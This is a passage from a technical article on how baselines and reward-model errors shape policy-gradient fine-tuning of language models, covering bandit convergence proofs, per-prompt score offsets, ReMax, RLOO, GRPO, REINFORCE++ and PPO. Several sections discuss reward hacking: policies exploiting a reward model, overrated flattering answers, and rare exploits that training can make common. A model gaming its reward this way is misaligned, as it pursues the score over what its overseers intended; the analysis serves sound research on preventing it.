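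With two arms, the minimum-variance baseline is safe because either draw moves the policy towards the better arm. Theorem 1 shows that it can fail with three. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a uniform start, b⋆ is about 0.57, which is below 0.7, so drawing the middle arm reinforces it. As the middle arm becomes dominant, b⋆ falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, because the minimum-variance formula gives little weight to an output that is already almost certain. The middle arm's advantage therefore starts at about 0.13 and only grows, so the product argument applies again and the policy can pick this arm forever. A gap baseline, here any value between 0.7 and 1, has a higher variance but reaches the best arm with probability 1.

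The minimum-variance baseline can fail in cases where a noisier one succeeds. Chung and colleagues conclude that the important factor is how likely an update is to go in a bad direction, and they doubt that minimising variance is a meaningful goal.

### From arms to sequences of moves

The proofs cover only single choices, but the researchers also trained agents in a grid of four rooms. The best goal, worth 1, was in the farthest room, and goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 were in the rooms next to the start. They again used the natural gradient and pairs of baselines with equal variance, and averaged the results over 50 runs. With ε = −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policies stayed more random and earned more reward, though they had not fully converged either.

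The results with the ordinary gradient are less consistent. In the same four rooms, the sign of ε at first made little difference. The researchers suspected that ε was out of proportion to the advantages, which ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1, so they scaled it to match. After that, the higher baseline earned less. In a smaller grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, agents with higher baselines found the better goal more often, although a high enough baseline added so much variance that performance fell. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the two kinds of gradient differ.

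### Why the mean reward avoids the trap

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* supplies the missing explanation for the mean reward, again with the natural gradient. Suppose the policy picks arm a almost every time, and let r̄ be its mean reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a is

r(a) − r̄ = Σ_{a′≠a} π(a′)(r(a) − r(a′)) ≤ 1 − π(a).

As the policy approaches certainty, drawing *a* again reinforces it less. With b⋆, however, the middle arm's advantage did not shrink.

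The baseline affects how fast the other arms lose probability when the policy keeps drawing one arm a. With no baseline and positive rewards, the logit of a grows in proportion to the number of consecutive draws t, and the total probability of the other arms falls exponentially. With the mean reward as the baseline, the logit grows only like log t, and the total probability of the other arms falls no faster than 1/t. Because the sum of 1/t diverges, the chance of drawing a forever is zero. Once the policy has drawn better arms often enough, the mean reward rises above r(a), and from then on each draw of a makes a less likely.

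The paper proves that, with this baseline, the policy's expected shortfall in reward shrinks at the rate O(1/t), even though the variance of the updates is unbounded. This differs somewhat from the explanation given by Chung and colleagues, who still blamed variance that explodes when some arms have almost no probability. To fix this, they sampled from a separate policy that keeps trying every arm and reweighted the updates accordingly, which guarantees convergence for any bounded baseline.

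Variance still matters. Very high baselines perform poorly in the small grid because of it, and in the two-armed problem the minimum-variance baseline would have prevented every failed run. But a baseline also affects which arms the policy samples later, and a bound on one step doesn't account for that.

Convergence can be very slow despite the O(1/t) guarantee, because the constant depends on the lowest probability that the best arm ever reaches. In a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, a policy started with 88 percent probability on an arm with a mean reward of 0.95. It stayed near that reward for about 8 million steps before it moved to the best arm, which had a mean reward of 0.97. The theory also assumes that the trainer knows the policy's true mean reward and, when rewards are noisy, uses the sampled arm's true reward to set the step size. In practice, the trainer has to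 estimate both.

### How much of this applies to language models

The clearest failures above occur only with the natural gradient, which PPO, RLOO and GRPO don't use. In the two-armed problem with b = −1, drawing the worse arm lowers θ by α/(1 − p) under a natural-gradient update but only by αp under an ordinary one, so the ordinary steps shrink as the policy approaches the worse arm. Even if the policy keeps drawing that arm, p falls only about as fast as 1/(αt). The sum of these terms is infinite, so the policy doesn't stay trapped forever. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better of two arms whatever the baseline, provided the step size decreases at a suitable rate.

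Later proofs remove most of the conditions. Mei and colleagues showed that the ordinary gradient converges at constant learning rates without variance reduction, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proved convergence to the best arm for every constant learning rate, however large. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended this to policies whose logits are linear in shared features, provided the features meet certain conditions. These policies are a little closer to language models.

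These theorems describe the limit of endless training, which a policy can take very long to approach. In the two-armed problem with b = −1, the probability that the policy has drawn only the worse arm after T steps falls roughly as T^(−1/α). With a step size of 0.5, this probability halves each time T grows by about 40 percent, but with a step size of 5, T must grow 32-fold. Consistent with this, some low-baseline runs with the ordinary gradient, three arms and a step size of 0.5 had not found the best arm when training stopped, even from a uniform start. When each of the two worse arms started at 48.7 percent, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to find it.

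Fine-tuning runs use small learning rates, and Chung and colleagues found that the baseline's effects diminish when the learning rate is small. Large batches should also help, since a batch of N draws misses an arm of probability p with probability (1 − p)^N. But a language-model batch is spread over many prompts, so N for each prompt is only the number of outputs sampled for it. If the policy gives the best kind of answer 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 outputs contains no such answer 85 percent of the time, even in a batch of thousands. Unlike the bandits, a language model shares parameters across prompts, so training on other prompts may make that answer more likely.

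The baselines in common use also make the trap less likely. A group mean estimates the policy's mean reward, so it should have much the same stabilizing effect. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group reinforces nothing. A KL penalty, where used, keeps the policy near the starting model, which usually prevents it from becoming deterministic. The baseline alone therefore seems unlikely to lock a language model permanently onto a bad answer very often. It more plausibly affects the speed of training and how quickly the policy stops trying alternatives.

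Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, tested the ordinary gradient on small neural networks in a simulated advertising auction, not on text. The network bids against a rival that always bids 5, and lower bids lose. If an update pushes most bids below 5, nearly every sampled reward is zero. REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies each of those samples' gradients by zero, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. A positive baseline gives losing bids negative advantages, which helps while the policy still wins sometimes. Once winning bids no longer appear in the samples, the negative advantages don't consistently push the policy back toward them.

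The results for the baseline were mixed. In the first set of runs, with a fixed learning rate and three random seeds per setting, it changed none of the outcomes:

- At the lowest learning rate, all three runs collapsed early, with or without a baseline.
- At the middle one, two collapsed and the third stayed at a low reward, again in both conditions.
- At the highest, no run ever reached a useful reward.

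After the researchers switched to a smoother output function, a learned baseline made training much steadier at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Without the baseline, runs at that rate kept dropping out of the high-reward region and recovering. At 10⁻⁴, runs failed both with and without the baseline.

Limiting the size of each update worked better. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by the length of the gradient, so that no step could exceed a set distance in parameter space. All 18 REINFORCE runs with the original output function then kept a high reward, nine with a baseline and nine without. Three seeds per setting in one environment can't establish much about the size of the effect, but the results fit the view that a baseline helps by making updates less aggressive. On that view, a baseline should help less when something else already restrains the updates, as a small learning rate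 or clipping may do in fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained an actor-critic, in which a value network's predictions partly replace the observed rewards, as in PPO with λ below 1. The step limit did not prevent several of these runs from collapsing. In a separate diagnostic run without the limit, the researchers examined the value network shortly before a collapse. Under the current policy, losing bids were worth about 10 and bids just above 5 were worth about 15, but the network's predictions implied values of about 0 and −5. The update therefore favoured losing bids, and a smaller step would still have moved the policy in the wrong direction.

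### If the second arm is overrated

Everything above except that value network relies on accurate rewards. No experiment here tests a biased reward model, so what follows is inferred from the theorems, which hold for whatever rewards the algorithm receives.

If a reward model adds 0.5 to the middle of the three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, that arm scores 1.2. The gap between the two highest scores then lies between 1 and 1.2 instead of between 0.7 and 1, a shift like the one in the three-answer example. A baseline inside the new gap leads to the middle arm with probability 1, and so does using the mean score as the baseline. Because both baselines lead to the highest-scored arm, every run ends with a true reward of 0.7 instead of the 1 available from the best arm.

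A committal baseline is less reliable at ending training on the higher-scored arm, which can occasionally help when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the reward model in the two-armed experiment had ranked the arms the wrong way round, so that the arm with a score of 0 was truly the better one. The 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs that ended on the lower-scored arm would then be the successes, and the minimum-variance baseline would never succeed. This is still a poor argument for low baselines, because they reinforce whatever the policy already tends to sample and so help only if it happens to sample the good answer early and often. In the three-armed experiment, for example, the starting policy put 88 percent of its probability on the arm worth nothing.

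Errors too small to change the ranking can also matter. If the reward model adds only 0.25 to the middle arm's reward, that arm scores 0.95 and the best arm still ranks first. But a fixed baseline of 0.85, which guaranteed success with accurate rewards, is now below the middle arm's score, and the natural gradient can settle on that arm permanently. Using the mean score as the baseline would still lead to the best arm eventually, but the bound on its shortfall for noisy rewards is inversely proportional to the gap between the two highest scores, which has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05. All else equal, the same guarantee takes six times as many steps, and a run that stops earlier may leave the policy mostly on the overrated arm.

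## Reward models whose scores are offset from prompt to prompt

Each bandit problem had a single situation, so one number could serve as the baseline. Fine-tuning mixes thousands of prompts, and the reward model may shift the scores of all answers to a prompt x by an offset c(x) that differs from prompt to prompt. The offset doesn't change the expected gradient, but it can make training much noisier, and removing it was one of the main reasons for moving to per-prompt baselines.

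### What preference data leave open

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarisation, write the reward model's loss for one pair of answers to a prompt as

loss = −log σ( s(x, y₊) − s(x, y₋) )

where s is the reward model's score, σ the logistic function, y₊ the answer a person preferred and y₋ the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. An offset c(x) appears in this difference once with a plus and once with a minus, which is why the data can't determine it. More preference data of this kind would not help.

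*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward models equivalent if their scores differ by an amount c that depends only on the prompt, and notes that c is still arbitrary when people rank several answers instead of two. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If an answer to prompt 1 outscores an answer to prompt 2, a suitable choice of c reverses the order without changing the loss.

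In practice the level comes from the network. Huang and colleagues start from a fine-tuned language model and add an output layer with random weights. All prompts share these parameters, so training the model to separate the answers to one prompt also shifts the scores for others. The resulting offsets needn't be large, but scores can vary widely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *ReMax* that rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and from −8.125 to 7.56 after a full pass through the data. They attribute the spread to differences between prompts, such as a request for a short story and a question about a capital city. Some of the spread must also reflect real differences in quality, so these ranges don't measure c(x) alone.

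### Two prompts with opposite offsets

Suppose two prompts each have a good answer worth 0.8 and a weak one worth 0.4. The reward model gets the 0.4 difference between each prompt's answers right, but it adds 1 to every score for the first prompt and subtracts 1 from every score for the second. The mean of all four scores is 0.6, and the per-prompt means are 1.6 and −0.4.

| Answer | True reward | Score | Advantage, batch mean | Advantage, per-prompt mean |
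|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, good | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Prompt 1, weak | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Prompt 2, good | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Prompt 2, weak | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

With the batch mean, the update reinforces both answers to the first prompt and suppresses both answers to the second, but the expected gradient is unaffected. If the policy gives each answer half the time, and one parameter per prompt sets the probability of the good answer through a logistic function, then u is 0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the weak one. For the first prompt, the batch-mean update is +0.6 after the good answer and −0.4 after the weak one, which averages to +0.1. For the second prompt, the corresponding updates are −0.4 and +0.6, which also average to +0.1. With the per-prompt means, all four updates are +0.1.

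(This treats the means as fixed numbers. Computing them from samples that include the answer itself only rescales the average update, as with the group mean.)

The offset's cost is noise. The batch-mean updates have a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of 0.1, so it takes 25 samples per prompt before the standard error falls to the size of the signal. With offsets of ±5 it would take 625, because the added variance is c² E[‖u‖²] here and grows with the square of the offset. With per-prompt means there is no noise at all in this example. (That is a coincidence of the even odds, but the insensitivity to c(x) is general.)

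This noise can slow learning because of how optimisers scale their steps. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so noisier gradients lead to a smaller step in the useful direction.

Offsets also affect how the policy changes from one update to the next. On the first prompt, drawing the weak answer and taking a step of size 1 lowers the probability of the good answer from 0.50 to 0.40, which makes another weak draw more likely. On the second prompt, drawing the good answer lowers its probability to 0.40, but drawing the weak answer, which is now more likely, raises it again. In the terms Chung and colleagues used for bandits, a batch-wide baseline makes training committal on prompts with a high offset and non-committal on prompts with a low one. Their experiments suggest that this matters mostly with large steps. If it does matter, the policy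 will lose variety fastest on the prompts that the reward model happens to score highly.

### From centring the scores to per-prompt baselines

Early RLHF work shifted the reward model's scores by the same amount for every prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, normalised the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training prompts and the original model's answers to them. They did this to keep the scale consistent during training, because in some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times in a run, each time with a new, randomly initialised output layer. For its later summarisation models (2020) and InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI instead shifted the scores so that human-written reference answers averaged zero.

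This centring removes a shift common to all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. In the two-prompt example, the offsets already average to zero, so centring would change nothing in the table. But these projects trained with PPO, whose value function can learn a separate level for each prompt, so the constant mainly gave it an easier starting point.

Li and colleagues point out limits in the alternatives that need little compute. Normalising rewards in advance doesn't account for their rise as the policy improves, and a moving average of recent rewards adjusts to that rise but not to differences between prompts. Their method, ReMax, adjusts to both without a value network. For each prompt, the policy samples one answer and generates a second greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. The greedy answer's score is the baseline for the sampled answer. The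 greedy answer depends on the prompt and the current parameters but not on the sampled answer, so the expected gradient stays correct. The reward model adds the same offset c(x) to both scores, so subtracting the baseline cancels it exactly.

ReMax generates a second response for every prompt but doesn't have to train a value network. On four GPUs, one pass through the data took 1.8 hours, compared with 2.9 for PPO, and the researchers put the memory saving at about 46 percent. GPT-4 preferred the ReMax model's answers to the starting model's in 81.4 percent of comparisons, a higher rate than for models trained with PPO or directly on preference pairs. Plain REINFORCE did badly in their tests, with far larger gradients on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But their version subtracts no baseline, so the general level of the scores affects its gradients as well as the differences between prompts.

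Li and colleagues prove that, with two answers, a greedy baseline lowers the variance if the better answer has a probability of at most one half. They note that it may raise the variance once that answer dominates. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the greedy baseline gives a variance of 0.073, even higher than the 0.058 for the average reward. But like the average reward, it follows the general level of the scores.

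RLOO and GRPO replace the greedy answer's score with the mean score of several sampled answers, which removes c(x) in the same way. Ahmadian and colleagues found the leave-one-out mean much more effective than a moving average over all prompts, although RLOO also draws more samples per prompt, which helps by itself. *SPPO* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, still used ReMax as a comparison method on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

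### The case for normalising over the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue for standardising advantages over the entire batch, typically 1,024 samples or more, rather than within each prompt. In the basic version, the policy generates one answer per prompt, and the trainer subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A second version samples several answers per prompt and subtracts each prompt's mean reward before standardising over the batch.

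Hu and colleagues make three objections to GRPO's per-prompt standardisation:

- The divisor depends on the same few rewards as the numerator, which biases the estimate.
- When all rewards in a group are nearly equal, the divisor approaches zero and the advantages explode.
- The policy learns to beat its own other answers to a prompt and not to reach a high reward overall, which encourages overfitting.

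The bias is real, and in the three-answer example it reversed the push on the best answer. The second objection is overstated, because the numerator shrinks along with the divisor. In a group of K answers, no standardised advantage can exceed √(K−1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. However, the multiplier on small differences in score grows without limit as the divisor shrinks, which does harm when those differences are errors.

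The third objection can't be right about baselines. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so it can raise its overall reward only by giving better answers to them, and subtracting a per-prompt mean leaves the expected gradient of that reward unchanged. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, a high reward compared with other prompts may also reflect only a high offset. If per-prompt methods do overfit, dividing by each group's standard deviation is a more likely cause than subtracting the mean, since the division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score almost alike.

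Offsets also weaken the useful part of the update in the basic version, because they increase the standard deviation it divides by. In the two-prompt example, the standard deviation of the four scores would be 0.2 without offsets and is 1.02 with them. After division, the gap between a good and a weak answer falls from 2 to 0.39. The average update keeps its direction, but its useful part is only a fifth as large, and the offsets also add noise. The second version subtracts the group means before it computes the standard deviation, so the offsets don't affect the divisor and the gap stays at 2.

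Yet the basic version did well in the one comparison with a learned reward model. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model built from about 700,000 preference pairs, and scored the results on a chat benchmark:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, basic | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
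| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| ReMax | 1 sampled, 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

The only method in the table without a per-prompt baseline did not come last, which suggests that offsets between prompts did not severely harm training. Apparently, either large batches average out much of the noise or this reward model's offsets were modest. The differences of one or two points may also be due to chance. The researchers add that GRPO's reward and its distance from the starting model both rose quickly, which they read as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. Larger steps would also be expected to cause faster drift, and standardising within groups often makes the steps larger.

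The other tests checked answers automatically, so a preference model's offset was not an issue. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO scored 95.0 percent on those problems and 0.0 percent on the next year's, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0 and 2.5 percent. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO scored 0.4 percent on the new problems and REINFORCE++ scored 40.0 percent. The gap is large, but the two models had also fitted the training problems to different degrees.

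For a harder task, in which a model writes Python code to solve mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues switched to the version of their method that subtracts the group mean. It averaged 24.10 percent across the benchmarks, against 22.58 for GRPO. They recommend this version when many samples are uninformative. So although they argue for batch-wide normalisation, they keep the per-prompt subtraction for difficult tasks and replace only the divisor.

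### Why PPO reacts to offsets

PPO's value network predicts the score from the prompt, so it should absorb the offset once it has learned it. Suppose the network starts by predicting 0.6 for both prompts in the example, which would be correct without offsets. The advantages then match the batch-mean column, and they approach the per-prompt column only as the predictions move towards 1.6 and −0.4.

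Wu and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They call an algorithm invariant if it makes identical updates on the same batch under equivalent reward models. PPO is not invariant when the value network starts from the same weights in both cases, because adding c(x) to the scores changes the advantages immediately but changes the value network's predictions only later. They see this mismatch as one source of PPO's instability.

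Their alternative, P3O, samples two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. With fresh samples the update is

½ ( s₁ − s₂ ) ( u₁ − u₂ ).

The offset cancels in the first bracket, so P3O is invariant to it. The P3O paper also proves this invariance for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a value network. Multiplying out the P3O formula gives ½(s₁ − s₂)u₁ + ½(s₂ − s₁)u₂, which is RLOO with two samples. P3O differs from RLOO only when it reuses older samples, because of its probability ratios and its own form of clipping.

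The theorem concerns individual updates, not PPO's objective. At λ = 1 and before any clipping, two equivalent reward models give the same expected gradient.

In tests on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue, P3O balanced reward against distance from the starting model better than PPO, and GPT-4 preferred its dialogue answers to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. But P3O also treats the whole answer as one action and has no value network, so its advantage can't be attributed to invariance to prompt offsets alone. Training PPO twice, on reward models that differ only in their prompt offsets, would isolate the effect of the offsets better.

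### Subtracting the score of the starting model's answers

A trainer can also measure the offset before training begins. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. They sample up to five answers to each training prompt from the starting model, score them with the reward model and store the mean. During PPO training, they subtract this mean from the score of each new answer to that prompt. They call the difference a contrastive reward and present it as a way to make training robust to a faulty reward model.

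The stored mean depends only on the prompt, so it is a baseline, and it removes c(x) completely. With few stored answers, it introduces a smaller offset of its own, because an unusually high or low score stays in the average for the whole run. This may be why the method's lead over ordinary PPO on helpfulness prompts (wins minus losses) grew from 2.9 percentage points with one stored answer to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five.

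The main comparison used Llama models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers, and human annotators decided the cases it left open. The lead over PPO was 17.7 points for harmlessness, 28.0 for summaries and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. For helpfulness, the paper gives 23.0 points in one table and 18.5 in another. The 23.0 is probably a copying error, because its row is identical to one for a different comparison. The harmlessness and summary leads were each measured on about 100 prompts, so their standard errors are roughly 7 and 9 points.

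Two other reward models, used as judges on the dialogue data, rated the new method above PPO, one in 54.4 percent of cases and the other in 77.2 percent. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, a Mistral model scored 6.90 with contrastive rewards and 6.88 with PPO. The method probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the subtraction. Shen and colleagues found that subtracting made the rewards smaller, so they multiplied the contrastive reward by the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. This factor changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which the subtraction alone would not do. As written, the factor is unstable at the start of training, when the policy still equals the starting model and the contrastive reward averages about zero.

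The claim of robustness rests on a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a bad answer 1 with probability e₀ and a good answer 0 with probability e₁, and that its errors are independent once the true rewards are given. If the policy's answers are good with probability P and the starting model's with probability P₀, then

average score = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) P

average contrastive reward = (1 − e₀ − e₁)(P − P₀).

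Subtraction removes the offset e₀. The factor 1 − e₀ − e₁ gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, which Shen and colleagues list as a benefit of contrastive rewards. But this factor also multiplies P in the first line, so the expected gradient is (1 − e₀ − e₁)∇P with or without the subtraction.

The theorem also assumes that the reward model is equally likely to overrate every bad answer to a prompt. This excludes errors tied to features of the output, which subtracting a baseline cannot remove. If the reward model in the two-prompt example also overrates the weak answer to the second prompt by 0.5, the scores become −0.2 for the good answer and −0.1 for the weak one. Subtracting their mean removes the offset but leaves −0.05 and +0.05, so the update still favours the weak answer.

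Whether a reward model's error is the same for every answer to a prompt or varies with the answer depends partly on the policy. A reward model that overrates long answers adds nearly the same bonus to every score when all the answers to a prompt have the same length, so the bonus acts as an offset. Once the policy produces both long and short answers to the same prompt, the bonus contributes to the gradient.

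### When the value function is no longer just a baseline

A learned value function can remove the offset, but with λ below 1 PPO also uses its predictions in place of part of the observed score, which is known as bootstrapping. Write V_t for the prediction just before token t, and let T be the last token. The estimated advantage of token t, leaving out the KL penalty, is

A_t = λ^(T−t) s + (1−λ)( V_{t+1} + λV_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t−1) V_T ) − V_t.

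The last term, V_t, depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written, so it is a valid baseline and its errors cancel on average. The predictions in the bracket come after token t and depend on it. If the network overrates answers that open with a compliment, its prediction rises immediately when the policy writes a compliment, and the update reinforces those tokens even when the reward model gives the finished answer a low score. At λ = 1 the bracket disappears, leaving s − V_t.

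The weight on the actual score falls quickly with distance from the end of the answer. Even at λ = 0.95, the score has a weight of 0.36 for a token followed by 20 more and 0.006 for one followed by 100 more. In an answer of several hundred tokens, most of the training signal therefore comes from the value network.

Bootstrapping can turn a harmless prompt offset into a bias. Suppose the value network's predictions are correct except that it hasn't yet learned the offset c for some prompt. The formula then adds c·λ^(T−t) to the advantage of token t. At λ = 1 this is c for every token, whatever the policy writes, so it cancels. At λ = 0.95 a token that ends the answer receives the full c, while one that leads to 20 more tokens receives 0.36c. Until the network learns the offset, this pushes the policy to stop early on prompts with a positive offset and to keep writing on prompts with a negative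 one. This effect follows from the formula, and its size in real training depends on how fast the network learns.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared λ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 on the same kind of helpful and harmless dialogue data, and training reward fell steadily as λ decreased. They attribute this to the policy's starting point. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a policy trained from scratch, and reducing the noise further is not worth the added bias. The result dates from 2024 and concerns one family of models. It also measures the reward model's own score, so it shows that bootstrapping made PPO worse at raising that score, but not necessarily that it made the answers worse.

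Later evidence is indirect. In Kumar and colleagues' auction experiments, a value network misled the policy, but the experiments didn't involve a language model. In the tool-use test, Hu and colleagues' version with the group mean, which is in effect PPO with λ = 1 and no value network, scored 24.10 percent, compared with 21.85 percent for full PPO. This gap would be expected if bootstrapping hurts, but the two methods also normalise advantages differently.

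## Reward errors above and below the policy's average score

A per-prompt baseline removes only the reward error that all answers to a prompt share. Errors that differ between answers remain, and some do far more damage than others. Shang and colleagues classify these errors by whether the reward model scores the affected answer above or below the policy's mean score, and by how often the policy gives that answer.

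### How answers push each other

In their analysis, each answer y has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters θ. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected score in infinitely small steps. If A(z) is the score of answer z minus the policy's mean score, the gradient is Σ_z π(z)A(z)φ(z). Its inner product with φ(y) is the speed at which the logit of y changes:

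d/dt logit(y) = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩.

The first term is the answer's effect on its own logit. When the feature vectors have length 1, it equals the expected update in the three-answer example. The sum contains the effects of all the other answers on that logit. An answer that scores above the mean also raises the logits of answers with similar features, and one that scores below the mean lowers them.

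Suppose the feature vectors of the good answer A and the flattering answer B in that example have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, and the bad answer C's feature vector is orthogonal to both. With the biased scores, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.087 instead of 0.055, because half of B's update of 0.063 is added to A's. With the true rewards, B's logit rises at 0.023 instead of falling at 0.042, even though B's true reward is below the average.

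### Errors that do little harm

Under these dynamics the mean score never falls, because its rate of change is the squared length of the gradient. An answer that starts below the mean therefore stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit's update is always negative. Its logit can rise only if high-scoring answers have similar features. Shang and colleagues call a reward error on an answer that starts below the mean benign, unless that answer is the best one available. In that case, the error trains the policy to avoid the best answer.

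A "benign" error can still slow learning. If the reward model scored A and B correctly but gave C 0.4 instead of 0.1, C would still be below the mean of 0.6 and its logit would still fall. But the push on A would drop from 0.130 to 0.100, and the true expected reward would at first rise 28 percent more slowly.

Errors on very improbable answers also do little harm at first. In practice the policy rarely samples such answers, but Shang and colleagues show that their effect is small even with exact gradients, because each answer's term contains its own probability. They compare a policy trained on the reward model's scores with one trained on the true rewards. Let Z be the set of answers on which the two differ, Δ the largest error and B the length of the longest feature vector. If the starting policy gives Z a probability of at most

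2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then up to time T the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability of any set of answers.

The guarantee weakens very quickly as training time T increases. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the starting probability of Z must be below about one in a million for T = 1 (ten steps at a step size of 0.1) and about four in a hundred billion for T = 2. This is a worst-case bound, and real policies may stay close for much longer. Even so, a long enough run can make an improbable answer common if it has the highest score of all, so an exploit that the starting policy almost never produces may be harmless only at first.

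### Underrating a likely, mediocre answer

A reward model's error can also help training. Suppose the policy often gives an answer that is better than its average but well short of the best. That answer's logit grows quickly because its update is proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage, and the policy may settle on the answer long before finding the best one. If the reward model underrates the mediocre answer, the policy doesn't settle on it.

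Shang and colleagues demonstrate this with five outputs that share no features. The best earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and the other three earn −1. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 0.5 and the best with 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The table gives the initial rates of change when the best output starts at 0.05, calculated from the formula above.

| Score of the mediocre output | Mean score | Best output's logit | Mediocre output's logit | Best output's log-probability |
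|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.00 | +0.050 | +0.400 | −0.085 |
| −1 (underrated) | −0.90 | +0.095 | −0.050 | +0.122 |

With correct scores, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's, and the best output's probability falls even though its logit rises. In the experiment, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, for longer when the best output started with a lower probability. When the mediocre output was underrated, the policy moved directly towards the best one.

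When a low baseline led bandit runs to the wrong arm, the cause was unlucky samples, and a better baseline could prevent such failures. Here, though, the policy follows the exact gradient, which is the same for every baseline, so changing the baseline would not remove the stall. Shang and colleagues saw similar stalls when they trained on one sampled output at a time.

They also prove a version of the result. Let p be the starting probability of the best output. The time needed to come within a fixed margin of the best reward is at least of order p^(−14/13) with correct scores, and at most of order 1/p when the mediocre output is underrated. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio is only guaranteed to grow like p^(−1/13). Ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 3 when p is one in a million. The proof also requires narrow conditions. With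 a mediocre reward of 0.8, the bad outputs must start with a total probability between 4 and 8 percent, so the mediocre output starts above 90 percent. The experiments start well outside this range and still show the stall.

Low initial reward variance, an earlier explanation for slow training, doesn't account for this. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than one that ranks nearly all of them wrongly, if it gives almost equal scores to the likely answers. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline doesn't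 change the reward variance, which is distinct from the variance of the gradient estimate. In the five-output experiment, however, training is slower with correct scores, even though the reward variance starts at 0.82 with them and only 0.19 with the underrated output. The variance collapses later, once the policy gives the mediocre output nearly every time.

### When similar features reverse the result

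The five outputs had nothing in common, but a mediocre answer often resembles a better one. Shang and colleagues then kept the same starting probabilities and rewards, but gave the best output features of length 1.5 and varied their inner product with the mediocre output's features. With no overlap, the best output's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.11. With an inner product of −1.06, it initially falls at a rate of 0.31. With +1.06, it initially rises at a rate of 0.54, because raising the mediocre output's logit also raises the best output's. The stall was worst with the negative inner product. With the positive one, it was mild enough that the policy still reached the best output.

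The theorems also show that with a negative inner product, the policy may never reach the best output, even though parameters exist that would make it almost certain. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough, underrating the mediocre one permanently prevents the policy from reaching the best one, so the error that helped before is now harmful. An essay with one weak paragraph probably has more in common with a good essay than with a bad one, so the case for underrating mediocre answers may be weak in practice. That case depends on similarities inside the model that nobody has measured for this purpose.

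### Harmful errors and partial credit

Reward hacking usually means that a bad answer outscores the best one, so maximising the score leads to the bad answer. But a bad answer that scores below the best one can also do harm. If it is more likely than the best answer and scores above the mean, the policy can stall on it. The calculation is the same as in the table. If the likely output truly deserved −1, the first row would be the mistake and the second row the correct training signal, though the reward model would still rank the best output first.

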